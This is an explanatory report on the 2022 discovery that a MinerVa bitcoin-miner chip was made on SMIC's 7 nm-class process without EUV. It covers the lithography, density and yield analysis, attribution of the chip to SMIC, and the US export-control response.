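# The 2022 discovery of a 7 nm SMIC chip in a MinerVa bitcoin miner

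## SMIC, MinerVa and how 7 nm chips are made without EUV

On 19 July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights reported in a blog post, *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, that a chip from a bitcoin-mining machine appeared to come from a 7 nm process at Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis covered the find on 20 July in *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. On 21 July Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022) brought it to a general audience and added confirmation from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Until then SMIC had put its core capability at 14 nm, two generations behind 7 nm, and since late 2020 the US government had barred unlicensed sales to SMIC of equipment for making chips at 10 nm or below. The advance also mattered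 for AI because Nvidia's A100, its main chip for training AI models at the time, was made on a 7 nm process at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

### The companies and the chip

SMIC, founded in 2000 and based in Shanghai, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Asia Times ranked it fifth in the world by foundry revenue in 2021, at about a tenth of TSMC's size, with 64% of its sales in China and 22% in North America. Most of its business was in old technology, with processes of 40 nm and older bringing in about 91% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese SMIC Tapes Out First N+1 '7 nm' Chip*. The company has grown considerably since. Its revenue was $3.9 billion in all of 2020, while Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* (2026) gives $3.0 billion for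 the second quarter of 2026 alone.

Much less is known about MinerVa Semiconductor, the customer. Bloomberg described it as based in China, but Asia Times found a Canadian registration with three Chinese directors, one of them with an address in Henan province, and a company website with a blank "About Us" page. The American mining company Stronghold Digital ordered 15,000 MinerVa machines in April 2021, according to TheEnergyMag's *Stronghold to Settle Class Action Suit with $4.75M and 25 Bitcoin* (2024). By late March 2022 Stronghold had received 3,300 of them, and they ran at 50–70% of the expected speed. The shortfall could have come from the chip's design, the machine around it or SMIC's process, and Stronghold's figures don't show which. The deliveries do show that MinerVa was shipping thousands of machines to the United States before anyone published a look inside one.

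TechInsights, based in Ottawa, takes products apart, images the chips under electron microscopes and sells the results to subscribers. According to SemiAnalysis, it bought the MinerVa chip on the open market.

A bitcoin-mining chip repeats a single calculation. It adds a trial number to a short summary of recent transactions, runs the result twice through a fixed scrambling function (a hash) and checks whether the output falls below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the chip tries one number after another. It therefore consists of many copies of the same hashing circuit, each working through different numbers. It needs very little memory because each attempt depends on only 80 bytes of input. According to SemiAnalysis, a MinerVa miner held three boards of 120 chips each and drew 3,300 watts. Electricity is the main running cost of such a machine, so its designer has a strong reason to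 want a newer, less power-hungry process, even if that process can make little else.

### What "7 nm" refers to

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length such as 7 nm. Through the 1970s and 1980s, that number matched both the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches the current) and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. In the mid-1990s, chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than everything else, so the number no longer matched both. Transistors at the 130 nm node, for example, had 70 nm gates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. The numbers have kept falling on schedule since, partly because of marketing. In the TechInsights editorial *Nanometer Nonsense*, Gwennap complained that both leading foundries had let customers advertise 5 nm technology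 as 4 nm.

Engineers who want to compare two processes look at pitches instead. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, names three:

- **Fin pitch** is the spacing of the fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in a modern transistor (a FinFET).
- **Contacted gate pitch** is the distance from one gate to the next with an electrical contact between them. It has to accommodate the gate itself, the contact and the insulating spacers that separate them.
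- **Metal pitch** is the spacing of the wires in the dense lower wiring layers. Jones uses the second layer.

Transistor density depends largely on pitch, the spacing between repeated features such as gates and wires. Designers build logic out of small standard rectangles called cells, whose width is a whole number of gate pitches and whose height is a number of wire tracks, each one metal pitch tall. Tighter pitches make a cell smaller, and so do fewer tracks, which is how a process with fairly loose pitches can still reach a high density. In TSMC's first 7 nm process, the fins sit about 30 nm apart and the tightest wires about 40 nm apart. No important dimension is 7 nm. "7 nm-class" is best read as meaning that a process fits roughly as many transistors per square millimetre as the first processes that TSMC and Samsung sold as 7 nm.

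### Why one exposure is not enough

Chipmakers print these lines by lithography. A machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and later steps etch the pattern into the layer beneath. The finest pattern a single exposure can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines, uses to describe its own products. For a row of lines it reads:

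half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and it cannot go below 0.25. A mask of parallel lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines send those beams further apart. At least two beams must enter the lens and interfere on the wafer to print the lines. Engineers can tilt the illumination so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. At k₁ = 0.25, these two beams are as far apart as the lens can accept, and finer lines would send one of them outside it.

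Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the relevant kind use light of 193 nm. A film of water between lens and wafer, known as immersion, raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a k₁ of about 0.28, close to the best that factories manage, the result is:

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm, or a full pitch of about 80 nm

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use light of 13.5 nm and mirrors with a numerical aperture of 0.33:

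0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 11.5 nm, or a full pitch of about 23 nm

Factories run EUV at a higher k₁ than this, so they print wider pitches. An EUV machine can print wires at a 40 nm pitch with a comfortable k₁ of 0.49, while a DUV immersion machine would need a k₁ of 0.14, which is physically impossible in one exposure. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018 but never received it, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that ASML had not shipped any to mainland China.

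### From 80 nm to 40 to 20

Chipmakers get around the limit with multi-patterning, which uses several steps to build a pattern that no single exposure could print. One version, self-aligned double patterning, works as follows.

1. It prints lines at an 80 nm pitch with an ordinary immersion exposure and trims them to a width of 20 nm. These lines are temporary.
2. It coats the wafer with an even film 20 nm thick, which covers the tops of the lines, their sides and the floor between them.
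3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from the tops and the floor. Film remains only on the sides.
4. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, and the pitch is 40 nm.
5. It etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4 with thinner films, using the 40 nm walls as the new temporary lines. This halves the pitch again, to 20 nm. The technique is called "self-aligned" because the thickness of a film sets the spacing, so the factory does not have to line up a second exposure with the first to within a nanometre or two. Double patterning can make the 40 nm wires of a 7 nm process, but the 30 nm fins need quadruple patterning.

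The method has several drawbacks. Each critical layer needs extra rounds of deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. Small errors also carry over into later steps. If the printed lines are 2 nm too wide, the walls end up alternately 42 and 38 nm apart, and the spacing of the transistors or wires built on them is uneven too. The technique produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs additional "cut" masks to divide them into useful pieces, and each cut exposure must be aligned with the lines. Designers also have to draw their circuits as straight lines on a fixed grid. All of this lowers yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. For example, if twenty extra steps each ruined 0.5% of the chips, together they would ruin nearly 10%.

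Comparing two TSMC processes gives some idea of the penalty for not using EUV. TSMC's 6 nm process has design rules compatible with its first 7 nm process but uses EUV for some layers. TSMC wrote in its *2019 Annual Report* that having fewer mask layers could improve yield and shorten production cycles for the same products. TSMC was promoting a new product, but few comparisons isolate the effect of EUV so well.

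Commentators in 2022 disagreed about how small a process DUV could make. Asia Times called 7 nm its actual limit, and SemiAnalysis thought SMIC probably could not go further without EUV. Jones argued that 5 nm and 3 nm were theoretically possible, though heavily constrained and expensive, because quadruple patterning yields a 20 nm pitch, which is small enough even for a 3 nm process. The arithmetic supports Jones. Below 7 nm, the obstacle to DUV is the accumulating cost of masks, steps and lost chips, which a company with a patient enough backer can choose to pay.

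TSMC had already shown that 7 nm chips could be made without EUV. Its first 7 nm process, N7, had no EUV layers, as Jones notes. TSMC described 2019 as N7's second year, which puts the start of mass production in 2018. It did not use EUV in high-volume manufacturing until 2019, with a later variant, N7+. SMIC was attempting something that a competitor had done on a very large scale four years before the teardown, with the same general class of lithography machine. One of SMIC's two chief executives, Liang Mong Song, had worked at both TSMC and Samsung.

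### What was public before July 2022

SMIC had also been fairly open about its plans. On a call with analysts on 14 February 2020, Liang described N+1, SMIC's name for the process that would follow 14 nm. At the time, 14 nm had only just entered production and accounted for about 1% of wafer sales. He said N+1 improved performance by 20% and cut power by 57% compared with 14 nm. According to Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript*, he added that logic area fell "to 63%", which is probably a slip for "by 63%". A 63% cut leaves 37% of the area, or 2.7 times the density, which matches the figure Tom's Hardware reported from SMIC.

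An analyst asked on the same call how N+1 compared with 7 nm at TSMC and Samsung. Liang answered that in power and scaling "you can call it very close to 7", and that in performance it was worse, since the market benchmark for the same step was a gain of around 35%. He wanted it for low-cost products, with fewer masks than a normal 7 nm process. Neither N+1 nor its successor N+2 would use EUV for the time being. (SemiAnalysis later labelled the MinerVa chip's process N+2. TechInsights, which had the chip, catalogued it as *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET*.)

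The trade press then played this down. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called reports of a SMIC 7 nm process incorrect but understandable, given the comparisons SMIC was making. Shilov (2020), in *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology*, reported that SMIC did not want N+1 regarded as a 7 nm technology.

On the next call, on 14 May 2020, Liang gave two answers that look more significant in hindsight. Asked whether the equipment SMIC was installing for 14 nm and 12 nm could be upgraded for N+1 and N+2, he replied that "the equipment commonality is over 80%", and that SMIC would move some of that capacity to the newer processes because 14 nm was not very profitable. According to Alpha Spread's transcript, he also said that N+1 was not a general-purpose technology. SMIC would offer it to specific customers for specific applications and would probably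 not build a full library of ready-made circuit designs for it. A bitcoin miner fits that description well because its chip repeats one circuit.

The first outside evidence of working silicon came that October, when Innosilicon (2020), a Chinese chip-design company, announced that it had taped out a chip on N+1 (sent a finished design for manufacture) and that the chip had passed all its function tests. It claimed to have spent tens of millions of yuan adapting its design and to have helped SMIC through a yield bottleneck. Tom's Hardware noted that Innosilicon did not say whether this was a test chip or a product for a client. In November SMIC told investors that its "second-generation FinFET technology" was entering small-volume risk production, the trial manufacturing that precedes full qualification. The timing matches Liang's February forecast for N+1.

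When TechInsights published, Clarke argued in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected the event and that it was more a milestone than a shock. He had a point, and the link to MinerVa was already public too. Asia Times found a passage from 5 April 2021 in which the American hosting company Compute North wrote that MinerVa's MV7 miner used "the latest SMIC 7nm chip". MinerVa's own website showed a 7 nm chip and dated mass production to July 2021, but did not name the manufacturer.

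## What the teardown showed and what it could not show

TechInsights released its findings in stages, and its wording grew firmer. On 19 July 2022 it published photographs of the miner's circuit board and the bare chip, and stated only that SMIC "appears to have used" 7 nm technology. On 4 August it answered common questions from industry and the media. By 29 August, when it announced a comparison with TSMC, it was calling the process "truly 7nm technology".

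### Measuring the chip

A teardown like this begins with X-rays of the package, the housing that connects a chip to its circuit board. Technicians then remove the chip from the package, photograph its top layer of wiring, strip the wiring away and photograph the chip again at the level of the transistor gates. The photographs show the layout, but visible light cannot resolve structures 40 nm apart, so analysts cut thin slices of the chip and examine those structures under electron microscopes.

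TechInsights' catalogue entry for the MinerVa chip lists two such slices, at right angles to each other. A cut across the fins gives the fin pitch, and a cut across the gates gives the gate pitch. Wires change direction from one layer to the next, so each cut also shows every other wiring layer end-on. The analysts identified the materials from the X-rays that atoms give off under the electron beam and from the energy that electrons lose passing through the slice.

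TechInsights sells the measurements. Its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* lists four subscriber reports on the chip's layout and cell libraries, its materials and structure, the sequence of manufacturing steps, and how the process compares with other 7 nm processes. Jones declined to print the exact pitches and sent readers to TechInsights to buy them. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, noted that the free documents left out the pitch of the first metal layer, one of the main figures that define a process. Most of the public argument has therefore relied on relative statements such as "the same as TSMC's 10 nm", which outsiders cannot check without paying.

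The chip is small, at 19.3 mm² according to SemiAnalysis, or about the area of a square 4.4 mm on a side. A miner has 360 chips and draws 3,300 watts, so each chip uses about 9 watts, or slightly less after allowing for the fans and power supply losses.

### 7 nm or 10 nm?

This is a 10 nm process if judged by pitch alone. Jones reported that its gate and metal pitches match those of TSMC's 10 nm process and that its fin pitch is larger. Clarke had written in July that people in the industry generally considered SMIC's next process after 14 nm to be closer to 10 nm than to 7 nm. Wccftech's *Chinese SMIC Finishes Tape Out Of Its First Stage 7nm Equivalent Node* reported that Chinese analysts had already called that process "8nm".

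The case for calling the chip 7 nm rests on how SMIC arranged its transistors at those pitches. Its standard cells are six wire tracks high, a height TSMC reached only at 7 nm. At 10 nm, TSMC's cells were 8.25 tracks high and Samsung's were 8.75. At the same metal pitch, reducing the height from 8.25 tracks to six fits 1.38 times as many cells into the same area.

SMIC also made its cells narrower by using a single diffusion break to isolate neighbouring cells in a row, which sit on the same strips of silicon. This break takes up one gate pitch, while the older double diffusion break takes up two. A simple logic gate that needs two gate pitches for its own transistors therefore occupies three in total instead of four, and larger cells save proportionally less.

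Jones put the resulting density at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, very close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The other figures make this plausible. WikiChip lists TSMC's 7 nm process as about 1.6 times as dense as its 10 nm process. If SMIC reached the same density at 10 nm pitches, the shorter cells supplied a factor of 1.38, which leaves a factor of about 1.16 for the single diffusion break and any smaller savings. Clarke's objection that relaxed pitches mean fewer transistors per unit area is true when comparing cells of the same design, but SMIC had changed the design.

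Density figures like these describe the tightest packing a process allows, not a count of the transistors on a particular chip. SemiAnalysis has since opened its own teardown laboratory, STEEL. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) uses a common formula that excludes memory and gives 60% of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit between clock ticks.

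Memory is the weakest part of the case for 7 nm. Processors keep their working data in SRAM, which typically uses six transistors to store each bit. Factories pack SRAM cells more tightly than ordinary logic, and a cell works reliably only if its transistors are closely matched, so a process can produce good logic well before it produces good dense memory. A bitcoin miner needs hardly any SRAM. Clarke reported TechInsights' early view that the chip probably had scaled logic cells but not scaled memory, and the firm's technical note called it a possible "stepping-stone for a true 7nm process" that would have both. This view has held up fairly well, as the STEEL Team and colleagues describe the memory cells of N+2, the successor process, as unusually large for the 7 nm class.

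The teardown also could not establish speed, because microscope images do not measure it. The gate pitch was wide, however, and chipmakers often widen it to gain speed. A narrower pitch leaves less room for the gate, contact and spacer, and a shorter gate leaks current, a narrower contact has more resistance, and a thinner spacer adds capacitance. Jones suspected that SMIC had been forced to widen the pitch for this reason. That fits Liang's admission in 2020 that N+1 was behind 7 nm in performance.

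TechInsights classified the process as 7 nm because of the size of its standard cells. Its comparison of their height and width, as Clarke quoted it, placed SMIC "in the same 7nm group as Intel, TSMC and Samsung". The two sides agree on the measurements and disagree only about which of them should determine the node's name. The process qualifies as "7 nm-class" in the usual sense, which refers to logic density. The MinerVa chip is not evidence that SMIC could make a 7 nm-class phone or server processor in 2022.

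### A copy of TSMC's process?

SemiAnalysis quoted TechInsights' product brief: "Initial images suggest it is a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology." The later comparison was milder, noting many similarities. Jones accepted that SMIC might have adopted elements of TSMC's process but found a lot of differences. The table compares his description with WikiChip's figures for TSMC.

| | TSMC, first 7 nm process | SMIC, MinerVa chip |
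|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30 nm | Larger than in TSMC's 10 nm process |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | Same as in TSMC's 10 nm process |
| Metal pitch, second layer | 40 nm | Same as in TSMC's 10 nm process |
| Cell height | 6 tracks | 6 tracks |
| Diffusion break | Double | Single |
| Logic density | Very similar to SMIC's | 89 million transistors per mm² |

"Copy" is too strong a word for SMIC's process. A close copy ought to share TSMC's pitches, since the masks and much of the patterning depend on them, but none of the three matches. SMIC's process also has a single diffusion break, a more advanced feature that TSMC introduced only with its second-generation 7 nm process.

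Some resemblance was likely anyway, because both companies were trying to reach the same density with the same type of lithography machine, and Liang had worked at TSMC. According to Clarke, TechInsights estimated that SMIC took two years to go from 14 nm to 7 nm. TSMC took three years for the equivalent step from 16 nm, and Samsung, which stopped at 10 nm on the way, took five. A company following a proven route can be expected to move faster, even without stolen recipes. Images of a finished chip can't show whether SMIC's knowledge came from hiring, published research, studying a rival's products, or theft.

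### Who made it, and on which process

Jones's list of differences also helps to identify the manufacturer. In 2021 only TSMC and Samsung sold chips of this density to outside customers. By his account, neither had a process that combined 10 nm pitches, six-track cells and a single diffusion break. A TSMC chip passed off as Chinese would have had TSMC's dimensions.

Company records also point to SMIC. In April 2021, Compute North named it as the maker of MinerVa's chip. That October, MinerVa ordered 25,000 mining machines from AGM, a Beijing company that had previously sold financial software, according to CoinDesk's *AGM Receives Second Batch of Orders for ASIC Miners* (2021). AGM's press release, carried in Benzinga's *AGM Group Holdings Inc. Announces Launch Of ASIC Miner* (2021), described a chip "made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp.'s N+1 process".

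The relationship between AGM and MinerVa is less clear. The Block's *Who's behind AGM, the little-known Chinese company* (2021) found the name Zhu Bo both among MinerVa's directors and as AGM's chief strategy officer, but could not establish whether one company was relabelling the other's product or the two were developing it together. Their machines' specifications are nearly the same. AGM advertised about 100 trillion hashes per second at 3.4 kilowatts. Stronghold's MinerVa order, as reported by TheEnergyMag, works out to 100 trillion per machine, and a MinerVa miner drew 3.3 kilowatts. This evidence doesn't prove that the chip TechInsights opened was AGM's, but together with the chip's structure, it makes it safe to attribute the chip to SMIC.

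The miner's chip was made on SMIC's N+1 process, as TechInsights catalogued it. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also calls the process N+1, as do the STEEL Team and colleagues. SemiAnalysis has since dropped its N+2 label. Huawei's 2023 phone chip used N+2, so anyone who puts the miner's chip on N+2 as well will miss a generation of progress between the two.

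### The tools behind the chip

The teardown could not show which machines SMIC had used, which was the question with the most political weight. Abt wrote in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights' answers of 4 August, that the analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions, but that "there is no way to specifically identify" the tools.

Cross-sections hold some clues to how a chip was patterned. Multi-patterning can leave lines of slightly uneven width. In one wiring layer of SMIC's later N+3 process, the STEEL Team and colleagues measured widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm, which they interpreted as a sign of quadruple patterning. They could distinguish double from quadruple patterning but could not determine the wavelength of the light. They had also cut open a chip made on TSMC's 6 nm process, which is known to use EUV, and did not assign any of its layers to EUV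 from the images.

The claim that SMIC made the chip without EUV is therefore an inference. It is plausible because the chip did not need EUV, since TSMC's first 7 nm process had achieved tighter pitches than SMIC's without it. No one has shown that SMIC had an EUV machine, which also supports the inference.

US officials questioned this second point in 2026. Hawkins and Leonard reported for Bloomberg, in *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised with ASML's leaders the possibility that one of its EUV machines had reached China. Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, reported that ASML told Reuters it had never shipped an EUV machine there, nor any component specially designed for one. An ASML document that Bloomberg reviewed lists 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned,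 with none in China. ASML has an obvious interest in denying the claim, but a machine the size of a school bus that needs constant upkeep from ASML's own staff would be hard to lose track of. Senior officials alleged that ASML had shipped transport equipment and components, but they declined to provide proof and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine. Neither article places an EUV machine in China in 2021, when MinerVa said mass production of its chip began.

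Making a 7 nm chip without EUV is very different from making one without foreign tools, and TechInsights blurred the distinction. The headline of its 29 August post said SMIC had reached 7 nm "without access to western equipment & technologies", while the text beneath referred only to "the most advanced equipment technologies". A year after the find, TechInsights repeated the broader claim in *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung*. That claim went beyond what Abt had said a teardown could establish, and it was almost certainly wrong. CSIS wrote that every 7 nm factory in the world relies on controlled US technology. Industry experts told it that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment such a factory needs. Asked whether SMIC could have managed without US technology, Abt discussed only lithography, not the deposition, etching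 and inspection machines in which American companies are strong.

### Volume and yield

The teardown could not show how many chips SMIC had made. TechInsights described the chip as a low-volume product, and Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited", but he based this on the difficulty of making 7 nm chips without EUV. Customers' records provide better evidence. The 3,300 machines that Stronghold had received by March 2022 contained about 1.2 million chips, assuming the usual 360 in each. A standard 300 mm wafer holds roughly 3,500 chips of this size, so SMIC needed at least 340 wafers to make them. That is real production, but small for an industry in which a single factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

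MinerVa was probably not SMIC's largest customer for N+1 chips. The mining-machine maker Canaan told investors in August 2020, before Innosilicon's announcement, that it had received working N+1 chips from SMIC. The Energy Mag's *Did Bitcoin Mining Help Expedite Huawei’s Kirin Chip Comeback?* (2023) identifies Canaan's A1246 miner as an N+1 product and attributes almost all of the computing power Canaan sold in 2021 to that model. That total is nearly 70 times the advertised capacity of the machines Stronghold had received. SMIC supplied only 22.7% of Canaan's wafers in 2020, however, so it is uncertain what share of the chips in Canaan's 2021 machines came from N+1. Even a modest share would mean SMIC had been making 7 nm-class chips in quantity well before TechInsights found one.

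Yield is just as invisible, because a buyer only ever sees chips that passed. Small chips can also sell profitably from a process that would be hopeless for large ones. The simplest model scatters defects at random over the wafer and assumes that any defect kills the chip it lands on. The average number of defects per chip is then the chip's area times the defect density, and the share of chips with none is:

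yield = exp(−area × defect density)

At an illustrative rate of 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the 0.193 cm² MinerVa chip would have about 0.1 defects on average, and 91% of the chips would work. A 6 cm² chip, the scale of a large AI processor, would have three defects on average, and 5% would work.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 19.3 mm² | Yield at 600 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 5% |
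| 1.0 | 82% | 0.2% |

Canaan's chairman said in September 2021 that the yield of the A1246 had passed 90%, which The Energy Mag cites as a sign that N+1 was maturing. If Canaan's chip was about the size of MinerVa's, the same process could have yielded about 4% or more on a 600 mm² chip. The yield model behind this estimate underestimates yields for large chips, because real defects tend to cluster and because designers include spare cores and switch off faulty ones. Similarly, a mining chip with one dead hashing circuit can keep working with the rest.

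## What licensing records and official statements show about Washington's response

The US rule that applied to SMIC when it made the MinerVa chip took effect on 18 December 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, added SMIC and ten related companies to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send US goods or technology to a listed organisation. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites China's doctrine of military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry, which SMIC has denied. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said in a department press release that the listing would keep SMIC from using US technology "to enable indigenous advanced technology levels" for military ends.

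### "Uniquely required"

The listing covered every item under US export rules. BIS would presume denial of license applications for items, including EUV technology, "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes" (10 nm and below). It would consider all other applications case by case.

Very little equipment is unique to 10 nm and below, because most machines that make 14 nm chips can also make 7 nm chips. Liang had put the overlap at over 80%, and industry sources told CSIS that it is sometimes above 90%. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell BIS that its machine also served older processes, and BIS frequently approved the sale. The rule did not cover some equipment that American companies built in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, because it did not count as US-origin. EUV lithography was almost the only equipment the listing definitely blocked,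 and stopping ASML from selling it took a decision by the Dutch government.

The rule also came late. In August 2020, four months before the listing, Canaan said it had working N+1 chips from SMIC. Dorsey & Whitney's *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* warned in January 2021 that SMIC might already have a good deal of the technology for chips below 10 nm. Stricter wording could have slowed SMIC's purchases of more machines and spare parts for N+1, but the process already worked by then.

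### What BIS licensed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee obtained BIS's licensing figures for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 and released them in October 2021. In that period, BIS approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers and 113 worth $61 billion for suppliers of the telecoms company Huawei. It granted more than 90% of the SMIC applications and 69% of the Huawei applications, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*, a Reuters report published by Deccan Herald.

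Michael McCaul of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, cited a different figure from the same data, saying BIS had denied less than 1% of the applications for the two companies. If both figures are right, nearly a third of the Huawei applications were neither approved nor denied. Alan Estevez, who took charge of BIS in spring 2022, later offered an explanation at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said that BIS returns many applications with questions and usually hears nothing back. He put the true approval rate for China at about 67% and added that companies don't bother to apply when they expect a refusal.

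The $42 billion also needs care, because a licence sets a ceiling on shipments that the supplier may never reach. The total is nearly eleven times SMIC's 2020 revenue, so SMIC cannot have bought that much from American suppliers in five months. The period also begins more than five weeks before the Entity List entry. According to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021), BIS objected that the figures were "an arbitrary snapshot in time". That is a fair criticism of the dollar total, but it does not explain why there were almost no denials. Because the rule presumed denial for advanced tools, so few denials suggest that hardly any applications were for tools that met the definition of advanced.

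BIS seems to have become stricter later in 2021. Industry sources told CSIS that after August it typically denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced facilities. Silicon UK's *US Mulls Fresh Restrictions On China's SMIC* also suggests a stricter approach, citing a July 2022 Reuters report in which sources said the Commerce Department was already judging SMIC's factories individually, though unofficially. Neither account includes figures. McCaul complained in July 2022 that his committee had asked for quarterly updates and received none, so the public numbers stop before the reported change. If the sources are right about August, the refusals began a month after MinerVa's stated date for mass production.

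### Attempts to change the wording

McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio of Florida objected to the wording almost at once, in a letter to Ross dated 21 December 2020. In *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, McCaul (2024) recalled their warning that limiting the restrictions to uniquely capable tools risked "few, if any, restrictions on SMIC".

A year later, Leonard and King (2021) reported in *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* that the Biden administration's National Security Council would meet to consider replacing "uniquely required" with "capable for use". The new wording would have covered machines that also make older chips, and so most of what the main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, sold to SMIC. The Defense Department and the National Security Council wanted the United States to act alone. The Commerce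 Department wanted other toolmaking countries to join first, because foreign rivals such as Tokyo Electron of Japan could otherwise take the American companies' sales. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that a control was "not effective" if China could get the same equipment from an ally.

The Commerce Department chairs the committee that decides on Entity List entries, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but changing an existing entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one department, including Commerce, could block new wording by that route. According to Bloomberg, the administration ruled out acting alone so as to give talks with its trading partners more time, and by July 2022 the talks had produced nothing.

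Rubio and McCaul wrote again on 17 March 2022 (Senator Rubio's office, 2022). They asked Raimondo to raise the threshold from 10 to 16 nm and to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing". They wanted BIS to deny everything that met the new test and to presume denial for all other items, including DUV lithography. They also asked for the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Their reasons included SMIC's record sales and the risk that it would pass technology to Russia. They did not accuse SMIC of having reached 7 nm, and they accepted that the listing was "hampering its ability to make the most bleeding-edge semiconductors".

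In July 2022, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Wants China's SMIC to Stop Making 14nm Chips* also stated that the 2020 restrictions had forced SMIC to cancel N+1 and N+2.

### The reaction in July 2022

Estevez almost certainly testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 July 2022, the day TechInsights published its post. The Commerce Department's file of his opening statement (Estevez, 2022) carries that date, and a footnote by the law firm Mayer Brown gives the same date, citing the committee's own page. Mayer Brown's main text gives 20 July, however, and the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a trade lobby, gives 10 July, which was a Sunday.

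Nobody at the hearing seems to have known about the 7 nm chip. McCaul attacked the licensing of SMIC in his opening statement without mentioning it, and the notes of the questioning in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Talks China Export Controls, CHIPS Act* do not mention it either. Several members asked about limits on chipmaking tools. Estevez replied that BIS was looking at them with allies, but that he was "pretty confident" it had stopped the highest-end items of US origin, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Conducting Outreach on New Export Control Regime Focused on China* (2022).

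House Republicans reacted on 21 July, the day of Bloomberg's article, in two posts collected by the Daily Caller News Foundation. In one, McCaul recalled telling BIS 18 months earlier that its policy on SMIC would be "utterly ineffective", and added, "Now, we're learning the policy has failed." In the other, Republicans on the Financial Services Committee wrote that Raimondo and the leaders of BIS "should focus more on stopping tech transfers to China", and less on matters that belonged to the Treasury. McCaul was right about the wording, though the March letter shows that he too had thought SMIC was further behind.

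A Commerce Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that the administration would keep working with allies on "effective controls on semiconductor production" to stay generations ahead. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed that SMIC had reached 7 nm, and did not defend the licensing record. The National Security Council did not respond.

Congress was then finishing the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for American chipmaking and research, and a Chinese advance would have been a useful argument for it. Two documents from those weeks connect the bill with Chinese chipmaking, but the SMIC chip appears in neither. In the record of his hearing, Estevez called the bill "absolutely essential". The other document is a letter of 28 July from seven senators, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer (Office of Senator Rubio, 2022). They warned that Chinese companies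 were "rapidly gaining ground" and mentioned the pending $52 billion, but the company they named was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips. Someone may have raised the SMIC chip in a floor speech, but there is no sign that it mattered much to the bill.

### From company letters to a public rule

The next restrictions came in private letters. BIS can require a licence for a particular kind of export by sending a company what exporters call an "is-informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. Zhou reported for the news site TechNode that Bloomberg, on 29 July, cited sources at Lam Research and KLA who said BIS had told them in the previous two weeks to stop supplying China with equipment for chips below 14 nm. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, described the change as a move from 10 nm to 14 nm, according to Caixin's *U.S. Expands Ban on Sales of Chipmaking Gear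 to China* (2022). SMIC was then the only Chinese company making 14 nm chips.

At the end of August, BIS sent letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD restricting sales of their best AI processors to China. The letters became public around 1 September. On 12 September, Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters report that the US Chamber of Commerce had told its members to expect, before the November elections, formal rules codifying the letters to toolmakers and chip designers.

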